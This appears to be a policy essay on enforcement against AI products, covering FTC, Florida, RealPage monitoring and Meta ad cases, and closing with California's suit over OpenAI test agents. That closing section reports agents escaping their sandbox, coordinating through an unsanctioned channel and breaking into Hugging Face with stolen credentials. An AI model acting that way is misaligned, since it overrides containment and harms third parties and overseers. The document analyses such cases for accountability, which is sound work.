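The FTC still brings cases about AI, but most now concern what companies claim about their products. Air AI sold entrepreneurs a conversational AI business opportunity. The FTC alleged that the company made unsupported claims about the product's performance and buyers' likely earnings, and misrepresented its refund guarantees. The proposed order would impose an $18 million judgment and ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities. Cox Media Group agreed to pay $880,000, and its two partners $25,000 each, over "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used conversations overheard by smart devices.

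These cases require little theory about AI, because a buyer who loses money to a false earnings claim suffers the same harm whether the product is a chatbot or a vending machine.

The policy statement that the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026 goes further into how AI systems work, addressing companies that steer a system's answers towards an undisclosed aim. The agency reasons that companies have marketed AI systems as tools that try to give the best answer they can, so users reasonably expect truthfulness. A chatbot might recommend the mattress of a company that pays its provider, while users believe it is choosing the best one. The provider may then have deceived them even if everything the chatbot says about the mattress is true. The provider could avoid this by disclosing the payment, but the FTC warns that a line in the terms of service is not enough. The disclosure has to be prominent enough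 to change what users expect.

The proposal treats ordinary mistakes more leniently. If the same chatbot recommended a poor mattress only because it misread the reviews, that alone would not necessarily be unlawful. To tell the two cases apart, the FTC would need to know why the system gave its answer, and it could seldom learn that from the answer itself. Internal instructions, training records and contracts with advertisers would be much more useful evidence.

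### Florida sues OpenAI

State attorneys general can take a harder line than the federal government. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the defendants broke the state's consumer law through deceptive and unfair practices, and that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, such as polluting a river, and a court can order whoever is responsible to fix it. The state also seeks an injunction against the alleged practices.

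Part of Florida's complaint is a conventional advertising case. It cites advertisements that show ChatGPT diagnosing crop problems and planning a farm, and quotes Altman describing GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong or invent facts. To show that ChatGPT is often wrong, the state cites an international study in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news contained errors or misrepresented the reporting. That figure covers several assistants and only questions about news, so it is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT gives farmers bad advice. Florida may find it easier to prove the lack of a warning than the error rate.

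Florida also makes far more serious allegations, including that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made children dependent on it. OpenAI's promises about safety, including those aimed at parents, connect these harms to consumer law. The state may only have to show that a promise was misleading to get an order about it. To win on nuisance, it would have to link the product to public harm, which is much more contested when a person acted after talking to a chatbot.

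One objection to deterrence is that a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Florida's claim against Altman as an individual answers that objection, because an executive who might have to pay has a personal reason to ask about safety. Florida alleges that he approved features and directed the conduct himself, and it would have to prove this.

The complaint relies only on state law and expressly disclaims any federal claim. This makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court and means a lenient FTC policy does not settle the outcome. Companies that operate nationally can also face different enforcement postures in different states.

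### What a settlement gains and loses

Florida may eventually settle, as most regulators do. The forms of settlement differ in ways that affect how much a firm has to lose:

| How the case ends | Does the firm admit a breach? | Does it pay a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the CMA | Yes | Yes, with up to 40% off |
| Undertakings to the CMA | No | No |
| Commitments to the AGCM | No | No |
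| RealPage's federal consent judgment | No | No |
| LivCor's settlement with nine states | No | Yes, $7 million |

LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone and one of RealPage's co-defendants, agreed to pay $7 million to settle rent-fixing claims by nine states (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). In the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), the company denies breaking any law, and both sides accept that a trial would probably have taken a long time and that its outcome was uncertain.

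The Justice Department gave similar reasons for settling with RealPage. It had considered going to a full trial and then seeking orders against sharing private data and against features that aligned rents. In its explanation of the deal, the department said the settlement was in the public interest because it avoided the "time, expense, and uncertainty" of a trial.

A settlement can save people more than a trial because it takes effect sooner. Suppose a pricing program adds $20 a month to the rent of 100,000 flats, costing tenants $2 million a month. A settlement that immediately removed 80% of the overcharge would save them about $134 million over seven years. A trial that took three years and had a 60% chance of producing an order to remove all of it would save them an average of $58 million over the same period. Even a certain victory would save only $96 million, because tenants would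 keep overpaying for the first three years.

The result depends heavily on how much of the overcharge the settlement removes. If it removed less than about 34%, going to trial would be better on average. The calculation also leaves out the refunds a court might order and the value of a ruling that other firms would have to follow.

A settlement can include design changes that a judge might hesitate to impose. The RealPage judgment specifies how old training data must be and requires any limit on rent increases to match the limit on decreases. Engineers and lawyers for the two sides could work out such details together, whereas a judge has to choose between competing experts. The settlement also required RealPage to help the department with its claims against the remaining landlords.

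The drawback of settling is that no court has decided whether RealPage's original software was unlawful. The Justice Department added six landlords to the case in January 2025. Its case page for *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists proposed settlements with the landlords Cortland and Greystar before RealPage's, and with LivCor a month after it. Each settlement may have made the next defendant more eager to settle. Each also left fewer companies to argue that landlords may lawfully use a common pricing program, a question other software suppliers would like answered.

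Settlement also affects private claims. Renters suing for triple damages cannot use the consent judgment as initial evidence that RealPage broke the law, although they could have used a judgment the department won at trial.

### Did RealPage get off lightly?

RealPage paid no federal penalty, and The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reported that the company had already made the platform changes the settlement required. On that evidence alone, the case looks like a weak deterrent. Another software company could copy RealPage's old design, profit from it for years and expect to stop without paying a federal penalty once the Justice Department sued.

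Renters had also brought class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A company that copied the old design would have to expect similar claims as well.

The private deals also narrowed what some states could recover. In July 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington could still seek fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords. They could not seek damages for residents, because the private settlements already covered those residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). That prevents the companies from paying the same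 renters twice, but it also makes the states accept a sum they did not negotiate.

### The public comments on the settlement

Under the Tunney Act, an American law on antitrust settlements, the Justice Department must publish a proposed settlement, invite comments for 60 days and reply to them. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. Few people comment. The department received one comment on its settlement with Cortland, according to the Federal Register (2025), and eight on its settlement with RealPage.

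The most detailed criticism of the RealPage deal came from the American Antitrust Institute. Besides asking for clearer definitions, it argued that the deal is based on a mistaken view of how recommendations influence rents. The settlement protects a landlord's right to reject a recommendation, but a rejected recommendation can still raise the rent. For example, a landlord might reject a recommended rent of $2,300 and charge $2,150 for a flat that would rent for $2,000 in a competitive market. The software's acceptance rate would be zero, yet the software may have raised the rent by $150. The institute therefore thinks the gap between recommended and final rents would be a better measure of the software's influence than how often landlords accept its recommendations.

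The institute also asked why RealPage would agree to train its models on old data without local detail, since limits that worked should make the software worse at predicting demand. It suspected that RealPage might know a way around the limits, for example by adding recent public data. The suspicion is reasonable, but RealPage's agreement is weak evidence for it, because a company may accept a less accurate product to avoid the risk of a worse outcome at trial.

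The institute also worried more broadly that other companies would treat the settlement as a list of what the law allows. It pointed to a 2015 letter in which the department reviewed an engineers' association's patent policy. The department had to update the letter five years later because people had wrongly cited it as an endorsement. Similarly, the department has already accepted RealPage's terms as a standard for software that other landlords use.

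The department continued to support the deal. On 1 May 2026, Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the department had told the court the deal fully resolved the problem of landlords using the software to inflate rents. Less than three weeks later, Dixon reported that the judge had approved the deal.

That approval is only weak evidence against the criticisms. The judge had to decide only whether the settlement was "within the reaches of the public interest", not whether it was the best available. Courts defer to the department's predictions about how well a remedy will work. They can't add allegations that the department left out, and the law does not require them to hear evidence. But the critics had not seen the evidence. David Fisher, who wrote the institute's analysis, told The Capitol Forum that he and his colleagues were examining the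 deal "as outsiders to the litigation".

Defenders of this arrangement argue that stricter review would discourage settlement, because a company would have less reason to sign a deal that a judge could rewrite, and the department would have to take more cases to trial. But under the arrangement, nobody has both the evidence and a duty to check whether the department is too optimistic. The department could address the institute's main doubt by publishing a comparison of rents and recommendations before and after the software changed.

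### Why the postures differ

All four authorities have had to deal with false answers from chatbots, so their responses can be usefully compared. The AGCM opened cases and accepted promises of clearer warnings, the CMA published guidance, the FTC proposed not to treat an error as a breach in itself, and Florida sued. The technology is much the same in all four places, so the differences in response must come mostly from the authorities.

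The enforcers' powers partly explain their different approaches. The CMA can impose a large fine without going to court, so firms have reason to take its letters seriously. The FTC usually cannot fine a firm for a first offence under its general law, so it has reason to seek a consent order, which can lead to penalties if the firm breaks it. Florida has to win in court or negotiate, but a public complaint puts pressure on OpenAI long before any judgment.

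Sending 100 letters costs a regulator much less than one contested case against a company as rich as OpenAI, so a small budget favours letters and settlements even if officials would prefer to establish the law in court. RealPage's promise to reimburse the government for the cost of proving a later violation reduces this problem for future breaches, but not for the original case.

The Rytr reversal is the best evidence for the influence of politics. The FTC reached opposite conclusions in 2024 and 2025 about the same company, on the same facts and under the same statute. Its powers and the clarity of the harm had not changed, so the likely explanation is its new leaders and a new presidential policy. Politics also affects the other authorities. According to Mayer Brown, the British government has directed the CMA to support growth by strengthening consumers' trust while deterring poor conduct.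 Most state attorneys general are elected, and a case about children and chatbots is easy to explain to voters.

Authorities also choose cases partly by how clear the harm is. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that the CMA concentrates on "more egregious practices where the law is clear". A compulsory £3 fee left out of the first price fits that description, because an official can find it in minutes and add up what customers paid. The harm from a chatbot's false answers is much harder to calculate. This difference probably explains better than any leniency towards AI why the CMA's first fines concern checkout pages. An AI refund agent whose logs recorded every wrongful refusal would be easier to pursue than a general chatbot.

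### Evidence that enforcement changes conduct

The best-known British figure is that 90% of the 54 firms that received CMA letters about customer reviews then improved their policies. Many of the businesses that received letters about pricing in November 2025 also stopped adding extra products by default, according to Cochrane. These results fit the theory of responsive regulation, but they do not show how much of the change the letters caused. The law had just changed, the CMA had published new guidance, and investigations of other firms were in the news. Some of the 54 firms would have improved their policies anyway.

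The CMA could run an experiment to test whether its letters change firms' conduct. Suppose it identified 200 firms with the same fault and wrote to 100 of them, chosen at random. If 90 of those firms fixed the fault within three months and 70 of the others did so without a letter, the letters would have changed the conduct of about 20 firms. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The CMA could then write to the other 100 firms, and because their letters would be only three months late, the harm to their customers would be limited. Test purchases would measure compliance better than published policies, particularly for AI agents, which may not follow the policy on the website.

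Evidence on AI systems is thinner and comes from individual cases. Aesthetify reworked its chatbot within two weeks of a complaint from a consumer association, but went to court rather than sign a binding promise. Meta made Muse's terms fairer after the CMA raised concerns. In both cases a light intervention produced a quick change, perhaps because the company could make it without giving up much revenue. RealPage changed a product central to its business only after years of private lawsuits and a federal complaint. Because the lawsuits overlapped, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

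*What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, pooled many studies of corporate offending and found that single measures, including punishment alone, had small or uncertain effects, while combinations did better. That favours a mixture of advice, inspection and penalties, like the CMA's, over any one of them. But most of the studies concerned older problems such as pollution and workplace safety, where an inspector can return to the same factory and measure the same thing, whereas an AI system may have changed by the time the inspector comes back.

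## Checking compliance after an order or commitment

A regulator checking whether a firm is obeying an order can skip much of the work of an investigation, because the limit is already in writing and the firm has agreed to open its records. The firm also usually pays for the checks. An investigator looking into the refund shop had to establish what its agent did and which law applied. If the shop then signs an undertaking to count 14 days from delivery, whoever checks compliance only has to compare its refund decisions with that promise.

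The tools for doing this run from weak to strong, depending mainly on how much control the firm keeps over what the regulator learns.

| Tool | Who does the checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The firm | It may not notice or mention a problem |
| Sworn certification | A named person at the firm | An honest mistake is not perjury |
| Internal audit | The firm's compliance staff | They work for the firm |
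| Outside monitor | An independent person, at the firm's expense | The appointment ends after a few years |
| Inspection by the agency | The regulator's own staff or experts | The agency has few people and many orders |

A simple case may need only the first of the five methods. Workado, which overstated the accuracy of its AI detector, must report to the FTC one year after the agency's order and then annually for three more years. The settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department over rent-setting software uses all five methods.

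### Reports, oaths and internal audits

The judgment forbids RealPage to discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on private data, at the meetings it holds for landlords who use its software. RealPage's antitrust compliance officer must attend every meeting or send someone with antitrust training. If anyone raises a forbidden subject, the officer has 30 days to send the department and the monitor a list of those present, along with any documents, chats and recordings. This should discourage open discussion of these subjects at the meetings, but landlords can still talk privately afterwards.

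RealPage's general counsel, compliance officer and pricing advisers must also sign statements every year under penalty of perjury. The general counsel swears that the company has obeyed the clauses on data and software features. The compliance officer swears, among other things, that they have carried out the required audits and covered the meetings. Each pricing adviser, meaning anyone at RealPage who helps landlords set rents, swears that they have not passed on other owners' private data.

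Perjury is a federal crime that can lead to five years in prison, but only if the person knew that the statement was false. If an engineer wrongly tells the general counsel that no recent leases went into a model, and the general counsel swears to this in good faith, RealPage has broken the judgment but the general counsel has not committed perjury. The oath is still useful because a lawyer who personally risks prosecution will probably ask for evidence before signing, and an inspector can begin by checking that evidence.

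The compliance officer carries out the internal audits on a "bi-annual" basis, in the judgment's wording. Here that most naturally means twice a year rather than every two years, since the officer must swear annually that the audits have taken place.

One of the two audits covers RealPage's software features, such as whether the limits on daily rent rises and falls are equal. The other checks that RealPage has deleted the records a new building borrowed from another owner once the building has two years of its own records. Neither audit covers the ban on training models with recent leases. For that ban, the judgment relies on the two sworn statements, the monitor and the department's own inspections, even though the ban is one of the hardest clauses to check from outside.

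### How RealPage's monitor works

The terms that the Justice Department negotiated give RealPage little say in who monitors it. The department asks the court to appoint the monitor, and RealPage may not oppose the request. RealPage may suggest three candidates, but the department can choose someone else.

The monitor drafts a work plan within 30 days of appointment. RealPage has 14 days to comment, and the department approves the final version. The monitor serves for three years from that date. The department can add up to 18 months, which don't have to start as soon as the three years end. For example, it could let the monitor's term end in 2029 and appoint a monitor again in 2031 if RealPage introduced a very different pricing model.

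RealPage pays the monitor and any experts the monitor hires, and failing to pay promptly is a violation. If RealPage disputes a bill, it must put the money into a separate account until the dispute is settled. It can object to the monitor's actions only for malfeasance, meaning serious misconduct, and must do so within 20 days. It cannot object because it disagrees about the scope of the monitor's job.

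The monitor can interview staff and read records, subject to reasonable protection for trade secrets and legal privilege. RealPage must tell all its employees every year that they may speak to the monitor without reprisal. Speaking to employees could matter as much as access to the code, since an engineer may know which old database still supplies data to a model.

### Reading the code and the training records

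The monitor can also inspect the software's code, pseudocode (a plain-language description of what the software does), and documents showing how RealPage trains its models and how the software sets rents. Each can reveal a fault that doesn't appear in the others.

Suppose the plain-language description contains the step "remove all records less than 12 months old". The monitor's programmer reads the code and finds a line that removes every record created within the past 12 months. But when a tenant renews, the database writes the new rent into the old record and keeps the original creation date. A record created three years ago may then contain a rent agreed last week. The description and the code both look correct, and only someone who compares the training data with actual leases will find the forbidden rents.

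The department has similar rights to copy records, question employees, examine the code and demand written answers under oath. These rights last for all seven years of the judgment, while the monitor serves for at most four and a half. Whenever there is no monitor, the department will need its own technical staff or hired experts. RealPage does not have to pay for an inspection that finds nothing wrong.

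### The timetable since May 2026

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement on 18 May. The judgment names no monitor and sets no deadline for the Justice Department to request one. The American Antitrust Institute had urged the department to request a monitor immediately and to pick someone with the necessary expertise, because the judgment lists no qualifications.

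Even if the court had appointed a monitor on the day it approved the deal, the department would not have received a report yet. The work plan would have been ready around the start of July, and the first report is due six months after the department approves the plan, so it would arrive around the New Year. Later reports are yearly, so the department would receive three in the monitor's first three years, at 6, 18 and 30 months after it approved the plan.

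RealPage's first sworn certificates were due sooner, probably in late May, 180 days after the court's interim order. So for most of 2026, RealPage itself provides the only evidence of compliance that the judgment requires on a fixed schedule.

### Landlords and certified software

The department has treated landlords differently, because the main issue is which software they use. Its first settlement, with Cortland in January 2025, was the strictest. According to the Federal Register (2025), Cortland had to stop using outside companies' pricing software or accept a compliance monitor.

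The Justice Department proposed a judgment with easier terms for Greystar that August. The company would avoid a monitor if all the commercial pricing software it used was certified or otherwise compliant by 1 April 2026. It would get a monitor if it used uncertified software after that date, or if a court found that it had broken any other term. The *Final Judgment* (2026) on Greystar, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, is dated 2 March, a month before the deadline.

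| Company | What brings in a monitor |
|---|---|
| Cortland | Using any outside company's pricing software |
| Greystar | Using uncertified software after 1 April 2026, or a court finding of another breach |
| Willow Bridge | Using uncertified outside software, or a court finding of another breach |
| RealPage | A request by the Justice Department, which RealPage may not oppose |

The software's supplier provides the certificate, which is sensible because a landlord can seldom inspect the code, but this is a fairly weak check. Greystar's general counsel must swear that the suppliers have provided their certificates, but not that the certificates are true, and the judgment does not require the suppliers to swear to anything. If a certificate were false, Greystar would have used forbidden software without anyone there having lied.

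Separate rules apply to RealPage's own software. On 1 April, Greystar needed a certificate from RealPage for any RealPage product it was using, because the court had not yet approved the judgment covering RealPage. The court approved it seven weeks later, which ended the requirement. Greystar can now rely on that judgment, and therefore on whoever checks that RealPage is obeying it. A thorough inspection of RealPage can protect the tenants of every landlord that uses its software, but any violation that a careless inspection misses can harm all of them.

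Managers can swap rents with rivals by phone as well as through software. The text proposed by the Justice Department would require Willow Bridge's compliance officer to audit the staff who manage its pricing each year, plus at least 12 randomly selected managers who run properties. If 5% of those managers were trading rents with rivals, a sample of 12 would have about a 46% chance of including at least one of them. Over five years, 60 audits would have about a 95% chance, though the officer would still have to recognise the problem during the audit.

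### DeepSeek's single report

The AGCM uses a much lighter method for chatbots. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its promises about warning users of false answers, and 120 days to report to the authority on what it had done. No outside monitor reads DeepSeek's code, and no executive signs under penalty of perjury.

This works well for the warnings, which anyone can check by opening the app, but much less well for DeepSeek's promise to invest in reducing false answers. Screenshots don't show how much a company spends on research or what that research achieves.

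A single report also covers only one point in time. DeepSeek could show the warning on day 120 and lose it in a redesign six months later, perhaps by accident. The AGCM could guard against this with little effort by having an official open the app on an unannounced day every month. Repeating the check on phones, on computers and in each language version would be better still, since a company may update one and forget another.

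### Meta's numerical targets

An American housing discrimination case produced a more exact limit than any in the rent or chatbot cases. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that the company's system for choosing who sees housing adverts discriminated by sex, race and other characteristics. For example, if a landlord aimed an advert at an audience that was half women, Meta's system might show it mostly to men. In a settlement reached the same day, Meta agreed to build a "variance reduction system" to narrow the gap between the audience eligible to see an advert and the people Meta showed it to.

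The two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023. According to the department's announcement, by the end of that year the gap had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. If half of the eligible audience were women, an advert would meet the 10% limit if women received 58% of its showings and miss it if they received 62%.

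Meta had to report its results every four months, and an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, was responsible for verifying them. Meta could choose how to build the system, but Guidehouse could check its output against a numerical target. This left much less room for dispute than a promise to try to reduce discrimination, or even a ban on using particular data.

A compliance target can measure the wrong thing. Basileal Imana and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, pointed out that Meta's targets counted how often it showed an advert, not how many people saw it. If 500 men see an advert for a flat once each and 100 women see it five times each, the advert has been shown 500 times to each group and the measured gap is zero, although five times as many men have seen it. Meta could also close a gap by showing an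 advert to fewer men instead of more women.

Imana and colleagues then bought real adverts to test the system. The system reduced the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. Guidehouse could have verified every figure correctly without revealing this, because the agreement set no target for cost or reach.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. An end date makes more sense for a repair that a company finishes once, such as deleting a database, than for an advertising system that it keeps changing, where the old gaps could return after the reports stop. Researchers could still buy adverts and measure who sees them, but the agreement would no longer be enforceable.

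### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor paid by the company it watches has a conflict of interest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

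The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under these rules were about 80% less likely than the others to report an illegal reading as a legal one, and the factories they audited later polluted less. Auditors in both groups had similar training and did the same work, so the difference came from who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their readings.

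RealPage's arrangement reflects part of this lesson. The company pays, but the department chooses the monitor, approves the contract and the work plan, and can ask the court for a replacement. A monitor who wants another appointment should therefore care more about pleasing the department than RealPage. The contract must also include conflict-of-interest certificates, which should help if a candidate hopes to sell consulting to RealPage or its customers later.

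A smaller problem is that the department has little reason to object to an expensive investigation, because RealPage pays for it. The judgment addresses this by limiting the monitor's pay to reasonable and customary rates, requiring the monitor to account for every cost, and letting the department seek a replacement if the monitor is not reasonably cost-effective.

No clause requires anyone to check the monitor's work by repeating it, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The department has the power to do so. It could pick one model a year, have its own experts examine the code and training data, and compare their findings with the monitor's. But it also has a reason not to check too closely, because it told the court that the deal solves the problem and a critical report would cast doubt on that.

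### What secrecy costs the public

The department and the monitor may share the monitor's reports only within the federal executive branch, except in court cases involving the United States or where the law requires disclosure. Renters will not normally see them, and neither will the states that, according to Law360, are still pressing their own claims against RealPage. A state could subpoena the monitor, but the monitor would have to warn RealPage before handing anything over, so that the company could object.

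Anyone can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department may withhold confidential commercial information. RealPage's confidentiality labels last 10 years by default, so a document the company submits in 2027 could keep its label until 2037, four years after the judgment is due to expire.

Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets, and employees may speak more freely if their words will not be made public. Publishing landlords' private rents would also give competitors the information that the judgment keeps from them.

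But if the department never takes RealPage back to court, total secrecy will make it hard for the public to know why. The company may have obeyed every clause, the monitor may have found several violations that RealPage quietly fixed, or nobody may have looked closely. Other software suppliers also lose a chance to learn which mistakes to avoid.

A one-page annual summary could fix much of this. It could state how many models the monitor examined, how many broke a clause and how long RealPage took to correct them, without revealing any code or rents. The department would probably need the court to amend the judgment first, because the current wording covers all information obtained under it, not just trade secrets.

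### Whether an approved model stays compliant

A company may retrain a model as new data becomes available, so the version that passed an inspection may soon be replaced. In its explanation of the RealPage settlement, the Justice Department (2025) wrote that the company must, on request, provide documents on how it trains its software and on "changes to these processes". The judgment itself does not mention changes, although the Greystar and Willow Bridge texts do. This difference may matter little, because the department can request the current documents again. However, it may not know when to ask, because no clause requires RealPage to announce that it has retrained a model.

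Suppose RealPage retrains a model every month and forbidden data gets into one of the year's 12 versions. A monitor who thoroughly examines one version at random has about an 8% chance of picking the affected one. Examining three raises the chance to 25%. Having RealPage keep a copy of every version, with a dated record of its training file, would be more effective. The monitor could then check the dates on all 12 and examine a few in depth.

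This works well for the ban on recent leases, because a file's age does not depend on what the model learned from it. The ban on local models is harder to check. RealPage is barred from using private data from other owners in models that can identify local effects, but a model can sometimes infer a location it was not given. If buildings in one city tend to have unusually high parking fees, a model trained on parking fees may learn to treat that city differently. It may start doing so from one version to the next, even though the code is the same and the training file is old enough.

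A monitor would have to test after each retraining whether the pricing model can infer a building's city from its inputs. One method is to train a simple program to predict the city from the same inputs. If the program does no better than chance, the pricing model probably cannot infer the city either. If the program is right 80% of the time, the monitor should change the inputs that reveal the city, such as the parking fee, and check whether the pricing model's predictions shift in ways that match local markets.

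The suppliers' certificates have the same weakness as a single inspection. Greystar must submit them once a year, so a supplier could certify its product in April, retrain it in May and have no duty to certify the new version until the following April. It would be better to require a new certificate whenever the kind of data or the method of training changes, with random checks in between to catch changes the supplier did not notice. If the department required one after every retraining and suppliers retrained monthly, most of the certificates would probably be copies of the last one.

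## What changes when the system is an autonomous agent

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the conduct of its AI agents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which is better known from cases about misleading advertisements. The case will show how far a law about business practices applies to software that chooses its own actions.

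### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the open internet. The agents found a way out, apparently looking for the test answers, and got into Hugging Face's systems partly by using stolen credentials. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but had not told them to attack another company.

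Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, reconstructed the events of the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that should have been working separately had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 1,200 agents communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

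Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing products, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. It makes three main claims:

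- OpenAI competed unfairly by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards;
- it deceived customers and the public by promising secure sandboxes and robust monitoring;
- its testing is a public nuisance, because any service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The larger figure may include minor incidents that had no effect outside the company, so the gap does not prove concealment. Nobody can judge that without a full list, and California says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about.

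Bonta had subpoenaed such information on 30 September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says it received blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes the state's account as an accusation of repeated obstruction.

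OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed out that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Its main point has some support, because Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But it is a poor answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised.

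California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks civil penalties, the return of improperly obtained money and any profits from the violations. On 22 November Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

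On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states argued in their letter that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued its own subpoena, which covers the attack on Hugging Face and any unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents during July.

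### A consumer law without a consumer

Under consumer law, regulators usually compare what a trader told a customer with what the customer got. But nobody had bought these agents, and the victim was another company. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so they were not deployed in the usual sense. An agent that can reach the internet can hurt the public during testing, yet regulators mostly leave testing alone because they assume a product can't do so before its release. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, although not tests in real-world conditions.

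California avoids the problem mainly by relying on OpenAI's statements about safety. If the company said it tested its models under strict control and it did not, that statement can be deceptive regardless of whom the agents attacked. The FTC used similar reasoning in its case against Workado, where it compared an advertised accuracy figure with the evidence behind it. California does not have to find a customer who relied on the statement, because when the state sues, it only has to show that the statement was likely to deceive people.

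A business that lets OpenAI's agents work on its own servers has more reason to care whether the company can contain them than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does. OpenAI could argue that users choose a chatbot for its answers and know little about how the company runs its tests, which is probably true of the person who wants a recipe.

The unfairness claim targets the testing itself and doesn't require a false statement, but the court has to accept that an internal experiment is a business practice, a phrase California courts have read broadly. The nuisance claim is weaker on scale, because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a substantial number of people and the agents attacked only a few organisations. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint as a public nuisance, but that paint was already on the walls of many homes. A judge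 may be reluctant to treat the risk of another attack the same way, particularly if OpenAI has repaired its sandbox by the time of trial.

California also has a law written specifically for advanced AI, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, but it would have been of limited use here. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to KQED, this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

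SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own published safety plans, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law over an earlier model, told Fortune (2026) that a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. Not For Private Gain found that the plan OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 applies largely to models it deploys externally. An older, stricter plan covers models used inside the company, but breaking it may not lead to a penalty under SB 53. The general law therefore applied to conduct that SB 53 had mostly left out.

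### How counting decides the penalty

California asks for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, or $5,000 if both are liable. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| An incident OpenAI disclosed publicly | 27 | $135,000 |
| A loss of control OpenAI admitted to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
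| An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action during the attack | 17,000 | $85 million |

The last number comes from a Hugging Face post that described more than 17,000 automated actions, as KQED reported. A single action might be one command, and many actions can be part of the same attack. California would have a better argument for counting each organisation the agents entered, or each test OpenAI ran without proper safeguards.

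For the deception claim, the court would count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts had counted individual communications, such as brochures, and charged $1,250 for each. If OpenAI made the same false promise in 20 documents read by a million people, the penalty would be $100,000 if the court counted documents and $5 billion if it counted readers. A court can avoid both extremes because $2,500 is the maximum under the statute, and judges must consider how serious and persistent the conduct was and how much the defendant can pay.

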